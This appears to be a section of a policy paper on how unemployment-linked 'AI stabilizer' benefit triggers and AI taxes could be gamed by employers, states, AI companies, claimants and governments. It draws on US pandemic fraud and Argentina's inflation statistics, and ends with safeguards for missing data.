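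With national unemployment at 4.0 percent, an area needed 4.8 percent to qualify. These two counties are invented:

| Area | Labour force | Unemployed | Rate | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 100,000 | 6,500 | 6.5% | Yes |
| County B | 100,000 | 3,500 | 3.5% | No |
| A and B together | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% | Yes |

County B has lower unemployment than the country as a whole, but its residents also get the waiver when it is combined with County A. Combining counties can make sense, since people in one often work in the other. The Department of Agriculture tried in 2019 to restrict the practice to official labour market areas, but a federal court struck the rule down in 2020. In July 2025 Congress limited waivers in most of the country to areas with unemployment above 10 percent.

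An AI stabilizer could avoid both problems by using labour market areas that a statistical agency drew from commuting data before the law took effect. States could request changes when commuting patterns shifted, but not when a trigger was about to fire.

Legislators can also change the rule instead of the map, as Congress did after the 2008 recession when it loosened EB's look-back test. Each state had to adopt the change in its own law, and many did so while the federal government was paying the full cost. The change kept benefits going for people who still had no work, and it didn't involve falsifying any figures. Drafters should expect legislators to rewrite any rule that cuts off payments while unemployment is still at 8 percent, and would do better to write a rule that continues payments at that level.

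When states bear the cost of Extended Benefits themselves, they have an incentive to keep the program off. They can help do this by tightening eligibility rules and processing claims more slowly, which reduces the number of claimants and so lowers the insured unemployment rate.

### AI companies and what counts as use

AI companies could influence a trigger if its exposure scores relied on the companies' records of how people use their products. The claims clerks in the invented example scored 0.65 for observed use. If the AI company reclassified data entry as work that AI only helps with, which counts half as much, the clerks' score would drop to 0.40, and they might no longer count as exposed.

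An agency could compare several companies' records and classify a random sample of uses itself. It could also update the list of exposed occupations only once a year, so that a sudden change in one company's data would have no immediate effect.

A tax on AI use gives companies a more direct reason to alter what they report. Representative Greg Casar has proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power behind them to stop companies from manipulating token counts (Casar, 2026, *Tax AI to Create Jobs*). Models divide text in different ways, so a company could reduce its count by using longer tokens. Computing power is harder to disguise because there are separate records of chips and electricity. But the amount of computing power used also falls when models become more efficient, even if they displace more people.

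Companies could respond to the tax in other ways:

- **Splitting.** If the tax applied only to large companies, a group could divide its sales among several small ones. The usual remedy is to count all companies under common ownership together.
- **Repricing.** Suppose a company sells a package for $100 million, of which $60 million is for AI and $40 million for data storage. At 3 percent of AI revenue, it owes $1.8 million. If it relabels $40 million of the AI charge as storage, it owes $0.6 million. Casar's later bill also has a minimum based on the market value of tokens. If the tokens are still worth $60 million, 2 percent of that is $1.2 million, so relabelling saves half as much.
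- **Relocation.** A company could make its sales through a foreign subsidiary. European value-added tax on digital services deals with this by depending on where the customer is, and an AI tax could do the same.

The minimum needs a reliable market price, which is hard to establish when a company sells tokens only as part of a package. Auditors could use the price of a similar model sold separately, but the company would dispute which models were similar.

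### Claimants and organized fraud

An individual claimant cannot noticeably move a national statistic, but organized fraud can take a great deal of money from a programme launched in a hurry. GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic UI, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid. The Labor Department's inspector general put improper payments, which also include honest mistakes by claimants and states, at $191 billion or more.

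Criminals used stolen identities, sometimes to claim in several states at once. The new programme for self-employed people was especially vulnerable because it accepted applicants' own statements about their past earnings until Congress required documents at the end of 2020. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* also blames decades of underfunding and old technology. By the time state agencies had the new programmes working, fraud rings had learned how to exploit them.

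The problem predates the pandemic, but the pandemic made it worse. The Congressional Research Service reports that estimated improper payments exceeded 10 percent of UI benefits in 14 of the past 18 years. The House has twice voted to give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring pandemic fraud cases. A separate bill, the Stop Unemployment Fraud Act, would make states check claims against records of new hires, deaths and prisoners. Checking claims before payment is more useful than prosecuting fraud years later, when most of the money is gone.

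Fraud checks can also block genuine claimants. California froze about 1.1 million claims as suspicious at the end of 2020, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that more than half were legitimate. A standing programme could verify identities in normal times, leaving fewer checks to rush through in a crisis.

A stabilizer that gives everyone on UI the same extra weeks gives claimants no reason to lie about AI, but wage insurance gives them a reason to underreport their new pay. The clerk whose pay fell from $1,000 to $700 a week would receive half the difference, or $150. If her new employer reported only $600 and paid the other $100 in cash, she would receive $200. Payroll tax records wouldn't reveal this, because the employer would give the tax authorities the same false figure. Auditors would have to look for wages that were unusually low for the job.

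### Governments and their own statistics

A government may want a low unemployment rate for political reasons. Tying benefits to that rate adds a financial reason, because a lower figure means lower benefit spending. Before an election, the government might instead prefer a rate high enough to start payments.

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, he acted hours after a report showed weak hiring in July and cut earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. He accused her of faking the numbers but offered no evidence. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release.

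No evidence has emerged that anyone manipulated the data before or after McEntarfer's dismissal. The Bureau has since reported job losses in several months (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the Bureau, as McEntarfer's successor. That same day, the Bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded her dismissal. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the Bureau would announce it in advance.

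Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose tampering. She thinks lost trust and withheld resources could do more harm in the long run. Mutikani reports an estimate that more than a third of senior positions at the Bureau of Labor Statistics were vacant at the start of 2026. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the administration will include statisticians among the roughly 50,000 federal employees it plans to strip of job protections.

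A government could make a trigger less reliable without falsifying any data, by cutting the household survey's budget. Shrinking the sample by a quarter would raise standard errors by about 15 percent. The AI-specific trigger that compares three-month averages two years apart would then be roughly twice as likely to fire in a given month when AI has had no effect (2 percent, up from 0.9).

Argentine officials interfered with the country's inflation figures. The government took control of the national statistics institute in January 2007. That year Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then a presidential candidate, told Spanish businessmen that about 42 percent of the country's sovereign debt was tied to an index that included inflation (MercoPress, 2007). Lower official inflation therefore meant lower payments to bondholders.

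Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, checked the official inflation figures against supermarket prices he collected online every day. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares online and official prices for the same kinds of goods from October 2007 to March 2011. Inflation in the online prices closely matched average official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, online prices rose by an average of 20.14 percent a year and official ones by 8.38 percent. Over the whole period, 100 pesos of debt linked to the official index would have grown to 135 pesos, while the online index more than doubled.

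The official figures still rose and fell at about the right times, so someone who checked only the direction of inflation might have missed the problem. Cavallo found it by comparing levels, and his results in the other four countries made it hard to attribute the discrepancy to his method.

An Argentine court convicted Guillermo Moreno, the former commerce secretary, of abuse of authority and of destroying public records. It found that he had pressed statisticians to give him confidential data and to change how they calculated the index, according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*. The offences took place between Easter 2006 and January 2007, so the conviction does not cover the years that Cavallo studied. An appeals court upheld his suspended three-year prison sentence in May 2025, eighteen years after the offences, and only the Supreme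 Court can still review it (Cholila Online (2025)). Prosecution this slow is too weak a deterrent to protect a benefit programme.

The government also pressured private economists who published their own estimates. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that one consultancy stopped publishing, citing "unjust persecution". An independent source is a useful check only if its owners can safely contradict the official figure.

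### When the figure never arrives

The US has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey from October 1 to November 12, and interviewers did not go back to collect the missing month. McEntarfer, by then out of office, wrote "No conspiracy here, folks" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). She explained that employers can supply old payroll figures later, but nobody can run the household survey retrospectively. California EDD's *Federal Shutdown's Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting* confirms that the states lost their October rates too.

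The missing October data affected the three-month averages for October, November and December, so a law that required three consecutive months of data would have had no valid average until January. The Bureau also decided not to publish estimates for the fourth quarter. Under Senator Schatz's reported plan, which requires high unemployment for two consecutive quarters, officials would not have known whether to wait, restart the count or ignore the gap.

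November's unemployment rate was less precise than usual. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the response rate fell to 64.0 percent, the lowest on record. The unemployment rate had to change by at least 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September.

Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November* filled the gap by assuming an October unemployment rate of 4.5 percent, halfway between September's 4.4 and November's 4.6. The post first gave a Sahm reading of 0.5, exactly the recession threshold, then 0.43 after a reader pointed out that the earlier low was 4.07 percent, not 4.0. Carrying September's rate forward instead would have given 0.40. Neither method triggered the rule, but in a closer case the choice of method could determine whether benefits started.

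The government already had a written fallback for missing inflation data, because it has to pay holders of inflation-protected bonds. If the consumer price index for a month has not appeared by the end of the following month, the Treasury assumes that prices rose at the average monthly pace of the latest available 12 months. TipsWatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) quotes the rule. Prices in September 2025 were 3.01 percent higher than a year earlier and the index stood at 324.800, so the substitute for October was

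324.800 × 1.0301^(1/12) = 325.604,

the number announced in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*. A derivatives trade association then recommended that private firms use the same number for new inflation contracts, to avoid the confusion of competing methods (Mondo Visione).

Unemployment needs a different formula because it can change direction quickly, and a trend may continue a rise that has already ended. Unemployment insurance claims remained available during the shutdown because states kept processing them, but they can miss a rise in unemployment. O'Trakoun (2025) found in *Phantom Figures* that the insured unemployment rate stayed at 1.3 percent while total unemployment was rising. The insured rate leaves out people looking for a first job, so it would be a particularly poor substitute if AI were mainly reducing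 hiring.

A stabilizer law could use this sequence:

1. If one month of a three-month average is missing, use the average of the other two.
2. If two or more are missing, keep the last valid reading. A sharp rise in the IUR may increase benefits, but a fall may not reduce them.
3. Do not end an expansion until two new months of data are available.
4. When late figures arrive, apply them to future payments only, and do not ask claimants to repay anything.

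The second and third steps favour paying too long over stopping too soon, which is reasonable for extra weeks of UI. A tax that rises with unemployment should probably stay at its current rate until the data return. Congress could keep the survey running through a shutdown by funding it in advance. Otherwise, a budget dispute could disable the trigger just when federal layoffs and unpaid wages are weakening the economy.

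### Which measures are hardest to manipulate

This ranking is a judgment based on the cases above, with the measures that are hardest to manipulate first.

| Measure | Employers | States | AI companies | Claimants | National government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National unemployment rate or share of people in work | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Somewhat, through staff, budget or methods |
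| State or local unemployment rate | Hardly | Somewhat, if they choose the areas | Hardly | Hardly | Somewhat |
| Unemployment gap between exposed and other occupations | Hardly | Hardly | Somewhat, if their data set the scores | Hardly | Somewhat, through the choice of method |
| Insured unemployment rate | Somewhat, by contesting claims | Easily, through eligibility rules | Hardly | Somewhat, through organized fraud | Somewhat |
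| AI sales or usage | Somewhat, by running models themselves | Hardly | Easily | Hardly | Somewhat |
| Number of certified workers | Somewhat | Somewhat, by filing more or fewer petitions | Hardly | Somewhat | Easily, through approval standards |
| AI layoffs reported by employers | Easily | Hardly | Easily, for their own staff | Hardly | Somewhat, through definitions |

The national unemployment rate comes first because it depends on interviews with tens of thousands of randomly chosen households, few of which would gain much by lying. Its weakness is that one government runs the whole survey, so the best checks are sources outside that government's control, such as state claims records and private payroll data. An agency could estimate how these series normally move with the unemployment rate and publish a warning when they diverge from it by more than they have in the past. The warning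 should start an audit but leave payments unchanged, because the gap may be real, as it was when the insured unemployment rate stayed flat in 2025.

The law should contain the full formula, including rounding and the list of exposed occupations, and the agency should publish the code so that anyone could catch an error like the one in the November Sahm reading. If payments were based on the first published figure, claimants would know what they were entitled to, and later revisions would affect only future months. Before a new method affected any payment, the agency could run it alongside the old one for a year.

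The law should penalize officials who order a figure changed as well as employers who falsify records, and it should protect employees who report either.

Finally, an independent body could certify each reading, checking only that the agency had followed the formula. Placing this body in Congress's audit office would be legally risky. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down an automatic budget-cutting law because it gave the head of that office, whom Congress can remove, the power to determine the cuts. The body could instead be a small board of statisticians within the executive branch, with long, staggered terms. If the board missed its deadline, the agency's published reading would take effect anyway, so a president could not stop benefits by leaving board seats empty.
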